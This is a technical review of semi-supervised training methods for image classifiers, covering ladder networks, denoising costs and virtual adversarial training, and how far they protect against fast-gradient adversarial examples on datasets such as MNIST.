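# Semi-supervised training with adversarial or denoising costs, and robustness to fast-gradient adversarial examples

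## Fast-gradient attacks and learning from unlabelled data

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make most classifiers misread images that they would otherwise get right. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. The best-known remedy is to train the classifier on such examples, but this requires a correct label for every training image. Labelling takes human effort, whereas images are often plentiful. One way to use unlabelled images is to penalise the classifier during training for reacting strongly to small changes in them. The questions are whether this reduces its errors on adversarial examples, and whether the benefit grows or shrinks as more labels become available.

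There is reason to expect some benefit from unlabelled data, because a classifier's sensitivity can be measured without knowing the right answer. One can change an image slightly and compare the classifier's probabilities for the two versions. If the probability of "seven" falls from 90% to 30%, the classifier is sensitive at that image, whether or not the image shows a seven. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) turns a comparison of this kind into a training cost. Denoising costs instead penalise a network for failing to recover clean images, or clean internal activations, from noisy ones.

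A low sensitivity penalty does not mean that a prediction is correct, however. A classifier that reads a certain seven as a one, and keeps doing so under every small change to the image, incurs almost no penalty. Miyato and colleagues use the classifier's current predictions in place of the missing labels, reasoning that these predictions should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. This reasoning is weaker when there are few.

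### One step along the gradient

Let x be the image, as a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. The loss L(x, y) increases as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce it. The input gradient g lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, which also computes the parameter updates in training, computes g with little computation. Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets wrong. Attacked error is the same share after an attack, and it is meaningful only when the attack and its budget ε, the largest change the attack may make, are specified.

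A model's error can be much higher on fast-gradient adversarial examples than on clean ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error was 1.6% on clean images, but rose to 99% when they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their attack follows from a linear approximation of the loss. For a small change r,

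L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·r,

where g·r multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's change and adds up the products. The attacker wants the r that makes g·r as large as possible within the budget, and the answer depends on how one measures the size of r.

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any pixel, so a budget of ε lets each pixel change independently by up to ε. The predicted loss therefore rises most when every pixel changes by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This step, r = ε sign(g), is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

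The L2 norm is Euclidean length, so bounding it limits the combined change to all pixels. A vector of fixed length has the largest dot product with g when it points in the same direction, so the step is r = ε g/‖g‖₂ and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. The name "fast gradient method" (FGM) covers the whole family.

Fast-gradient steps do so much damage because many small contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by at most ε can change the output by εmn. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the growth rate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Designers usually give a network smaller initial weights when it has more inputs, so an untrained network's vulnerability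 grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than linearly.

For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the worst change within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation whose accuracy is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its FGSM version, and found that it fails. The network's output changed slope more often in the FGSM direction than in random ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the linear term predicted the measured damage closely. Both findings can be true, since a function can change slope many times and still end up close to a straight-line prediction. The linear argument does not guarantee that one step finds the worst point. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the optimal change follows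 the same kind of formula, but with the gradient taken at the attacked image instead of the original, and the attacker does not know that image in advance. Multi-step attacks address this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

The label used in the fast-gradient formula can affect measured error rates. CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, uses the classifier's top prediction as the label unless the user supplies the true one. With this default, the step moves an image the classifier already gets wrong away from the wrong class, which may correct the prediction.

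### The same ε in three norms

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Under an L1 budget every unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker applies it, so the best plan is to put all of it on the pixel with the largest absolute gradient. The predicted rise is ε‖g‖∞, that is, ε times that largest gradient. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived one formula for every norm Lp with p above 1,

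r = ε sign(g) (|g|/‖g‖q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where the operations on g apply pixel by pixel. At p = 2 it gives the L2 step. As p grows without limit the exponent goes to zero and only the signs remain, and as p falls towards 1 the exponent explodes and the largest gradient takes everything.

Some software instead follows the pattern of the L2 step and divides the gradient by its L1 norm, giving r = ε g/‖g‖₁. The multi-step momentum attack in CleverHans contains this rule, and ego-thales's *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1* reported it in the FGM code of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The step uses exactly the L1 budget, but spreads it over all pixels in proportion to their gradients, including pixels where a change has little effect on the loss. The predicted rise in the loss is therefore only ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, which never exceeds the optimal step's ε‖g‖∞. IRT SystemX's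 *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* implements the optimal step and splits the budget equally among pixels that tie for the largest gradient.

A two-pixel image shows the differences. Let g = (3, 1) and ε = 0.3:

- The L∞ step is (0.3, 0.3), with a predicted rise of 1.2.
- The L2 step is about (0.285, 0.095), with a rise of about 0.95.
- The optimal L1 step is (0.3, 0), with a rise of 0.9.
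- The L1-normalised step is (0.225, 0.075), with a rise of 0.75.

The choice of norm matters much more with 784 pixels, the number in a 28 × 28 image, than with two. If every pixel moves by 0.3, the Euclidean length of the change is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. It is less if some pixels have zero gradient, or if the attack clips pixels that would leave the permitted range. Before any clipping, the L2 step has length exactly 0.3. The L1-normalised step has length at most 0.3, and only about 0.011 if the gradient has the same absolute size at every pixel. The table gives the lengths and predicted rises at ε = 0.3; its last column assumes a gradient of absolute size a at every pixel.

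| Step | Euclidean length | Predicted rise in loss | Rise for an even gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: ε sign(g) | up to 8.4 | 0.3 ‖g‖₁ | 235.2a |
| L2: ε g/‖g‖₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 ‖g‖₂ | 8.4a |
| L1, optimal | at most 0.3 | 0.3 ‖g‖∞ | 0.3a |
| L1-normalised: ε g/‖g‖₁ | at most 0.3 | 0.3 ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁ | 0.3a |

The predicted rises have the same order for any gradient, because ‖g‖₁ ≥ ‖g‖₂ ≥ ‖g‖∞ ≥ ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁. All four are equal only when a single pixel has a nonzero gradient. In an image with 256 grey levels, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows a change of about 76 levels at every pixel, while an L1 budget of 0.3 allows about 76 levels in total across the whole image.

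The same ε therefore does not give equally strong attacks in different norms. To compare norms fairly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the Lp budget to the L∞ budget times d^(1/p), where d is the number of pixels. On that rule, an L∞ budget of 0.3 on 784 pixels corresponds to 8.4 in L2 and 235.2 in L1. Shinoda (2017), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks and Virtual Adversarial Training*, which tests both adversarial and denoising costs directly, set ε = 0.3 in all three norms. A low error rate under an L1 or L2 attack of that size is weak evidence of robustness, and a high one would be surprising. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) similarly warn in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that, without a common implementation of attacks, a good score may reflect a robust model or only a weak attack.

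### Adversarial training with labels

Having found a cheap attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to use it inside training. Their training loss was the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its attacked version,

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε sign(g), y),

with a fresh attack computed against the current state of the network at each update. The same label y serves for both images, on the assumption that so small a change leaves the correct answer alone.

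They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.25 and a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Adversarial training also reduced clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger adversarially trained network averaged 0.782% clean error over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. Confidence in the remaining mistakes on attacked images was high, averaging 81.4%.

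As a control, the same team trained networks with random noise in place of the attack, either adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel or drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε. Error under attack stayed at 86.2% with the first kind of noise and 90.4% with the second, so training with random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. Denoising costs also use random noise, which is a reason for caution about them. The evidence is only indirect, though, because a denoising cost trains the network to remove the noise, while the networks in these controls only had to classify images despite it.

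The fall to 17.9% was a striking result in 2014, but it applies only to the single-step attack used in training. It does not show how the network would have performed against a multi-step attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated that, to a first approximation, averaging clean and FGSM losses is the same as adding a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁ to the ordinary loss. Adversarial training therefore flattens the loss around the training images, but only the labelled ones, because g is the gradient of a loss that involves the label. With 100 labels in a training set of 60,000, the penalty does not apply to the other 59,900 images, but a label-free cost could.

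### What unlabelled examples can add

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes semi-supervised learning as combining labelled and unlabelled data to exploit the structure of the input space when labels are scarce. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) gives 1 to 10% as a typical labelled share. Unlabelled images show which inputs are common and which are rare, but this helps a classifier only if the distribution of inputs is related to the classes. Three assumptions describe this relationship.

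The smoothness assumption is that two points close together in a dense region of input space should get similar outputs. The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, or equivalently that the boundary between classes runs through regions where data are sparse. The manifold assumption is that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Images of handwritten digits, for instance, vary in slant, thickness and shape, while nearly all possible settings of their 784 pixels look like static. The three assumptions come from a 2006 textbook by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien and are still in use; *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) sorts current methods by them.

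The cluster assumption explains how a penalty on sensitivity can make use of unlabelled data. If the boundary cuts through a cluster, many unlabelled points lie close to it, and small changes will move some of them across it. As Ouali and colleagues explain, requiring consistent predictions under small changes pushes the boundary out of the cluster and into a sparse region. The few labelled points then determine each cluster's class.

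Keeping the decision boundary far from the data helps with both semi-supervised learning and adversarial robustness, but the two aims only partly coincide. The smoothness assumption concerns dense regions, and an attacked image may lie outside them even though it is close to a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that classifiers do well on natural data and fail at improbable points nearby. A method can therefore classify clean images correctly and still leave the boundary within reach of an attack in some direction that natural images never take. The extent of protection should depend on which changes to the input the training cost covers and how large they are compared with the attacker's ε.

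Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains small colour photographs of digits on buildings. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. All three are fully labelled, so researchers simulate a shortage of labels by withholding most of them during training.

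MNIST is the easiest of the three datasets and the most unusual test of robustness. Nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a classifier that rounded each pixel to the nearer value would undo most of an L∞ change of 0.25 or 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their large budget partly on this ground, noting that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Rounding would not work this way on colour photographs, and robustness on MNIST may not carry over to them.

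## Denoising costs, 2014 to 2016

The denoising costs of this period derive from the denoising autoencoder, which had nothing to do with adversarial attacks. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Training needs no labels, because the input is also the target. However, a network with enough units can simply copy its input and learn nothing about the structure of the data. To prevent this, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a fixed share of each image's pixels to zero, chosen at random, and trained the autoencoder to output the undamaged image. To restore the missing pixels, a network has to capture how the pixels of real images depend on one another.

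Later work mostly adds Gaussian noise n instead of deleting pixels. If D is the whole autoencoder, the denoising cost is then the average over images and noise of

‖x − D(x + n)‖².

Vincent and colleagues trained each layer in turn as a denoising autoencoder, without labels, to get good starting weights for deep classifiers. They then trained the whole network on labelled images. The labels therefore did not influence which features the autoencoder kept in the first stage.

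### The ladder network

Rebuilding an image pixel by pixel takes details, such as the exact thickness of a stroke, that a classifier does better to ignore. The ladder network gives these details a route around the upper layers, so that one network can train on both tasks at once. Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, built it by adding labels to an unsupervised design of Valpola's. The classifier itself serves as the encoder, and each training update has four steps:

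1. The image passes through the encoder with Gaussian noise added to the pixels and at every layer. This gives noisy activations z̃ₗ at each layer l and noisy class probabilities ỹ.
2. The same image passes through the same encoder, with the same weights but no noise. This gives clean activations zₗ.
3. The decoder works downwards from the noisy output. At each layer it combines the reconstruction from the layer above with the noisy activations of its own layer, which arrive through a lateral connection. The result is a reconstruction ẑₗ.
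4. The cost compares ẑₗ with zₗ at every layer and, for labelled images, compares ỹ with the correct label t.

With N labelled images among M images in all, the full cost is

C = −(1/N) Σₙ log P(ỹₙ = tₙ | xₙ) + Σₗ (λₗ / (M mₗ)) Σₙ ‖zₗ(xₙ) − ẑₗ(xₙ)‖².

The first sum runs over only the labelled images, and the last runs over all the images. Layer 0 is the image, mₗ is the number of units in layer l, and λₗ is the weight on that layer's reconstruction error.

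For each unit, the decoder computes ẑ = v(z̃ − μ) + μ, a weighted average of the noisy value z̃ and an expected value μ that depends on the layer above. If clean values vary around μ with variance s² and the noise has variance σ², the best weight is v = s²/(s² + σ²). When the variances are equal, ẑ is halfway between z̃ and μ. If the layer above predicts the clean value closely, s² is small and z̃ gets little weight. This formula is optimal only for Gaussian activations. *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture* (2015) examined alternatives, and according to Shinoda, replacing the formula with a small multilayer network worked slightly better.

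Without batch normalisation, the encoder could reduce its denoising cost to zero by outputting constants, which are easy to denoise. Batch normalisation prevents this by rescaling each unit's values to zero mean and unit variance over each batch of images.

Rasmus and colleagues tested a fully connected network with five hidden layers on MNIST, mostly using noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 labels, their best denoising cost weights λ were 1,000 for the pixels, 10 for the first hidden layer and 0.1 for every layer above. The table gives clean errors, averaged over repeated runs.

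| Training cost | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cost with noise, no denoising cost | 21.74% | 5.70% | 0.80% |
| Denoising cost at the top layer only | 3.06% | 1.53% | 0.78% |
| Denoising cost at the pixels only | 1.09% | 0.90% | 0.59% |
| Full ladder network | 1.06% | 0.84% | 0.57% |

The denoising cost reduced clean error by a factor of about 20 with 100 labels, 7 with 1,000 and 1.4 with all labels. Noise alone does not explain this gain, because the comparison network in the first row was also trained with noise. Nearly all of the gain came from reconstructing the pixels. The figure of 100 labels is slightly understated, since Rasmus and colleagues also used 10,000 labelled validation images to choose their settings, as was customary. They did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

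### The case for protection

Vincent and colleagues pictured denoising in terms of the manifold assumption. Damage moves an image off the surface near which the data lie, and denoising moves it back, with larger steps from further away. An attacked image is also a real image plus an unnatural change, so a denoiser might remove the attack along with the noise. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, made the picture exact for small Gaussian noise of variance σ². The best possible denoiser is then approximately

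D(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x),

where p is the probability density of the data. It shifts each input in the direction in which the logarithm of the density rises fastest.

This argument applies to a denoiser that cleans images before the classifier receives them. It does not apply directly to the ladder network, which does not use its decoder after training and predicts from the clean pass through the encoder. Any protection has to come from the denoising cost's effect on the encoder's weights.

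A second argument does concern the weights. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network with outputs yₖ that trains on noisy inputs with a squared-error cost. Expand each output as a Taylor series in the noise. The first-order term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and the second-order terms leave an addition to the cost proportional to σ². Part of that addition involves second derivatives, but Bishop showed that it vanishes, to this order, at the minimum. Training with noise therefore comes to the same thing as training without it and adding the penalty

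(σ²/2) Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

averaged over the data. A fast-gradient attack works by means of exactly these derivatives, so shrinking them should weaken it.

Bishop's cost compares outputs with known targets, so it needs labels. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, considered a cost that needs no labels, the squared distance between the network's outputs for an image and for a noisy copy of it. For small noise, this too amounts to a penalty on squared derivatives. A ladder network with a denoising cost only at the top layer reduces to the same cost if one omits the decoder's correction and compares the noisy output directly with the clean one.

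For a full autoencoder the result is less simple. Alain and Bengio showed that with small noise the denoising cost is approximately

‖D(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂D/∂x‖²,

where the last norm is the root of the summed squares of all the derivatives. The second term favours a D that barely responds to its input, while the first requires D to respond to every real difference between images. The compromise is a function that stays sensitive along the surface of the data and becomes insensitive at right angles to it. That would be a good property to have against attacks that leave the surface. It says little about changes along the surface, such as those that turn one digit gradually into another.

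Both mathematical results assume small noise, and the noise in the ladder network is not small. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it typically has about the same Euclidean norm as an unclipped L∞ attack with ε = 0.3. Vincent and colleagues rejected smoothing as an explanation of their own method. They argued that setting pixels to zero is a large, non-additive change. Autoencoders with an ordinary weight penalty also performed worse than their method.

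### Random and worst-case directions

The main objection is that random noise hardly ever points in the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a linear score w·x + b, and the image x is changed by a vector of Euclidean length r. An attacker aligns the change with w and moves the score by r‖w‖. A random change moves the score only through its component along w. The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and for a random direction each averages 1/d. The component along w is therefore typically about 1/√d of the vector's length, and the score moves by about r‖w‖/√d. With 784 pixels, the attack moves the score about 28 times as far as noise of the same length.

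*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this √d gap for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly, and found that the predicted distances closely matched those of real deep networks. They also considered an attacker who can make any change within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that works without that restriction. If the subspace has 1% of the image's dimensions, the factor is about 10, whatever the size of the image.

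By the linear calculation, the ladder network's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, typically moves the score by 0.3‖w‖. An L2 attack with ε = 0.3 moves it by the same amount, while an L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 moves it by 0.3‖w‖₁, which is up to 28 times as much. If training with this noise makes a classifier tolerate typical noise and nothing more, it may hold up under an L2 attack of 0.3 and still fail badly under an L∞ attack of 0.3.

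The objection that random noise can miss the worst direction is weaker against an explicit penalty than it looks. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ measure how strongly the outputs respond to input changes along a set of perpendicular directions. Abbas and colleagues showed that a random-noise cost penalises the sum of these eigenvalues, whereas an adversarial cost penalises only the largest. A single linear score has just one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖w‖², so both costs penalise the same quantity. For perturbations of equal length, the random-noise cost is 784 times weaker, but a larger weight can compensate. A classifier with ten outputs has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, so a small-noise penalty on its outputs also includes the worst direction.

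The random-noise controls of Goodfellow and colleagues gave almost no protection against FGSM. Those networks trained on noisy images without a separate penalty. Abbas and colleagues noted that such training can be strengthened only by adding more noise, which also changes how far from each image the smoothing reaches. A ladder network has separate weights λ, but its most heavily weighted term applies to the reconstruction of 784 pixels, not to the class scores, and reconstruction requires sensitivity in many directions. Theory does not settle how much of the smoothing carries over to the scores. Abbas and colleagues reported no experiments, so they gave no error rates for clean or attacked images.

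### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

The earliest substantial test of denoising as a defence came from Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They trained four kinds of classifier on MNIST, with clean errors between 0.9% and 2.0%. Their attack was not the fast gradient method. For each image it searched for a small change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l, by minimising

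c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They set the constant c for each network so that at least 99% of the attacked images caused errors. Attacked error is therefore close to 100% by design, and the informative figure is the average distortion, which they defined as the mean squared change per pixel. A more robust network requires a larger distortion.

Filtering the images with a slight blur lowered the error on attacked images from 99.9% to 43.5% for the network with two layers of 100 units, but raised its error on clean images from 1.8% to 2.6%. Autoencoders lowered the error on attacked images much more. Gu and Rigazio trained one for each classifier to turn attacked images back into the originals, and placed it in front of the classifier. Error on attacked test images fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%. The autoencoders also worked on attacks made against other classifiers,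 with errors of at most 9.2%.

They then tried ordinary denoising autoencoders, trained on Gaussian noise and never on attacks. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, error on attacked images was between 4.9% and 11.5%, depending on the classifier. At 0.5, it was between 10.0% and 16.3%, so more noise in training made the denoiser worse at removing attacks. These figures are impressive for a defence that uses no labels and no knowledge of the attack, and taken alone they would support the idea that denoising pulls attacked images back to the data.

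But the attacks in these tests targeted the classifier without its denoiser. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a single longer network, so an attacker who knows about both can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combined network this way, they needed smaller input changes to fool it than to fool the classifier alone. The table gives the average distortions, along with those for a different defence, the contractive penalty.

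| Classifier | Alone | Autoencoder in front, attacked together | Contractive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

With the autoencoder in front of the classifier, attacks needed 41% to 60% less distortion to succeed. These figures are for autoencoders trained on attacked images. Gu and Rigazio reported the same weakness in the Gaussian-noise denoisers but gave no numbers. They suggested that an autoencoder trained without regard to the classification task adds its own blind spots. The low error rates showed only that the denoiser could clean up attacks designed without taking it into account.

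Gu and Rigazio concluded that the protection had to be part of the classifier's training. Their Deep Contractive Network adds a penalty on the derivatives of each layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Penalising the derivatives of the final output with respect to the pixels would have matched the goal more closely but required more computation. With the layer-wise penalty, the attack still succeeded on every image, but it needed 8% to 27% more distortion. Error on clean images rose by at most half a percentage point.

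The same study also compared random noise with the contractive penalty. For the classifier with two layers of 200 units, training with Gaussian noise on the pixels raised the required distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and noise at all layers raised it to 0.099. The contractive penalty raised it to 0.102, or to 0.108 when combined with noise on the pixels. Noise at all layers thus achieved about four fifths of the contractive penalty's gain, which fits Bishop's equivalence better than it fits the view that noise is useless against attacks. Both gains were small, though, and an increase of this size is compatible with the near-total failure of noise-trained networks under the much larger FGSM budget of Goodfellow and colleagues.

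The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) described contractive networks as reasonably robust to the kind of attack that Gu and Rigazio used, but noted that many stronger attacks had appeared since. Gu and Rigazio also did not vary the number of labels or combine a small labelled set with unlabelled images, as in semi-supervised learning, so their results cannot show whether the benefit of denoising depends on either.

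### Ladder networks and adversarial noise

*Adversarial Training with Ladder Networks* (Maroñas Molano, Albiol Colomer and Paredes Palacios, 2016) briefly reports an early fast-gradient test of an ordinary ladder network, though the study had a different purpose. The single network tested was trained on MNIST and had a clean error of 0.51%. FGSM raised its error to 6.87%, while random noise of the same size, which moved each pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount, raised it only to 0.61%. The attack thus added over 60 times as many errors as the noise, and Maroñas Molano and colleagues concluded that the ladder network is not robust to adversarial examples.

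That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They did not attack a similar network without the denoising cost, so the test is poor evidence about what the cost contributes. It may have helped a good deal, or not at all. They also did not give the numerical budget, describing it only as smaller than the rounding error of an 8-bit image, which is about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacked error of 6.87% would make the network remarkably fragile at a budget that small, but would be a respectable result at a budget of 0.1. The test is still good evidence that tolerance of random noise does not carry over to worst-case changes.

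Most of the study concerns adding adversarial noise to the ladder network's training. In one version, Maroñas Molano and colleagues added a fast-gradient step to the labelled images, on top of the usual Gaussian noise. In another, they also perturbed unlabelled images, treating the network's top prediction as the label. With 50 labels, average clean error was 1.75% for the ordinary ladder network, 1.42% with adversarial noise on labelled images, and 1.30% with prediction-based noise on both labelled and unlabelled images. With 100 labels, the errors were almost identical at 1.11%, 1.11% and 1.10%.

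Even the gain at 50 labels is uncertain, because the standard deviations between runs were 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points and the researchers chose the noise size using test error. At 1,000 labels, the step they selected for the labelled images had a Euclidean length of 0.0000002. A step that small cannot plausibly affect training, so the fall in clean error from 0.88% to 0.86% is almost certainly due to chance.

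Maroñas Molano and colleagues showed that an ordinary ladder network fails under a fast-gradient attack. They then built ladder networks that trained on fast-gradient noise, but reported only clean error for them. In 2017, Shinoda measured error under attack for ladder networks with and without adversarial noise.

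## Virtual adversarial training, 2015 to 2017

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced virtual adversarial training (VAT), which searches for the small change to an input that most disrupts the model's prediction. Unlike a fast-gradient step, this search doesn't need a label. Random noise doesn't need one either, but it rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues published a longer study of VAT that included a test of robustness.

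### The current prediction in place of the label

Ordinary adversarial training compares the classifier's output for an attacked image with the correct label. VAT compares it with the classifier's own output for the clean image. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the classifier currently gives to class y for image x. The difference between the two outputs is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

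D(r) = Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y|x + r)],

where r is the change to the image. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. With two classes, a fall from 90% to 85% in the probability of the first gives a divergence of only 0.01, while a fall from 90% to 30% gives 0.79.

The virtual adversarial perturbation r_vadv is the change that makes D(r) largest within an L2 budget, ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε. With N labelled images among M images in all, the full training cost is

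C = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ|xₙ) + (α/M) Σₘ D(r_vadv(xₘ)).

The first sum runs over the labelled images and the second over all images, labelled and unlabelled. In their benchmark tests, Miyato and colleagues kept the weight α at 1 and tuned only ε.

VAT treats both r_vadv and the clean prediction as constants when computing each update to the network's parameters. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tried letting r_vadv vary with the parameters, but its derivative was so unstable that the penalty did not work well. Fixing the clean prediction as well reduced test error further. Each update therefore pulls the prediction at the changed image towards the prediction at the clean one. If the clean prediction is wrong, VAT spreads the mistake to nearby images.

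### Finding the worst direction

The fast gradient method cannot find r_vadv because the gradient of D is zero at the starting point, r = 0. The two predictions are identical there, so D is zero, its minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. The labelled loss does not have this problem, since a prediction almost never matches a label exactly.

The next term of the Taylor series does depend on direction. For small r,

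D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. Among all r of length ε, this expression is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. An eigenvector is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The approximate worst change is thus ε times the unit top eigenvector, and the resulting penalty is ½ε²λ₁. For small budgets α and ε² therefore do the same job, which is why tuning ε alone can be enough.

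Computing H outright would take a lot of computation. For a 784-pixel image, H has over 600,000 entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixels. VAT avoids this with power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Any d is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of H, and H multiplies each component by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually outgrows the rest.

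Power iteration needs only the product Hd, not H itself. The product is the rate at which the gradient of D changes along d, so a finite difference approximates it:

Hd ≈ [∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)] / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ,

with a tiny step ξ, which Miyato and colleagues set to 0.000001. The zero gradient that ruled out the fast gradient method is a help here, because it leaves only one gradient to compute. The rescaling then removes the division by ξ.

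With one power iteration, each update has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled and unlabelled images, and compute the clean predictions.
2. For each image, draw a random unit vector d and move the image by ξd.
3. Use backpropagation to compute g, the gradient of D with respect to the change in the image, at that point.
4. Set r_vadv = ε g/‖g‖₂. (The algorithm as printed in 2017 omits the factor ε, but the accompanying equation includes it.)
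5. Compute D(r_vadv), and change the parameters to reduce its average together with the labelled loss.

Step 4 uses the same formula as the L2 fast gradient step, except that g comes from the KL divergence near the image instead of the labelled loss at the image. With K power iterations, each update takes K + 2 backpropagations, including the one for the labelled loss, so training with K = 1 takes up to three times as much computation as ordinary training.

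One iteration was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured clean errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four iterations. They inferred that the largest eigenvalue was far greater than the second largest, and warned that this might not hold for other data or models. Part of the explanation may lie in the structure of H. Abbas and colleagues showed that the matrix in the second-order approximation is a Fisher information matrix,

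H = Σ_y p(y|x) [∇log p(y|x)] [∇log p(y|x)]ᵀ,

with gradients taken with respect to the image. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, such a matrix has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are classes. For ten digits and 784 pixels, a single multiplication by H removes everything in d except its components along ten directions at most. Even if the result is not exactly the top eigenvector, it is confined to directions that affect the prediction, and nearly all of a random vector lies outside them.

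*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to compute the top eigenvector exactly, from a small matrix with one row and one column per class. This requires one gradient per class, whereas VAT needs one in total. The method also trains on the correct labels of the changed images, so it does not extend to unlabelled images.

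### The two-class case

Logistic regression shows how close VAT comes to the attack. Let p = σ(w·x + b) be the probability of class 1, where σ is the logistic function. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)w, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −pw. Weighting the two terms of H by the class probabilities gives

H = p(1 − p)² wwᵀ + (1 − p)p² wwᵀ = p(1 − p) wwᵀ.

This matrix turns every vector into a multiple of w. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², and the eigenvector is w/‖w‖₂. A single power iteration finds it exactly, unless d happens to be perpendicular to w. The virtual adversarial perturbation is therefore

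r_vadv = ±ε w/‖w‖₂.

For an L2 fast-gradient attack, the gradient of the labelled loss is (p − y)w, where y is 0 or 1. The step is −ε w/‖w‖₂ if y = 1 and +ε w/‖w‖₂ if y = 0. It lies on the same line as r_vadv, and the label determines only its sign. In this model, VAT therefore trains on the attack direction without using labels, which is a good reason to expect some protection.

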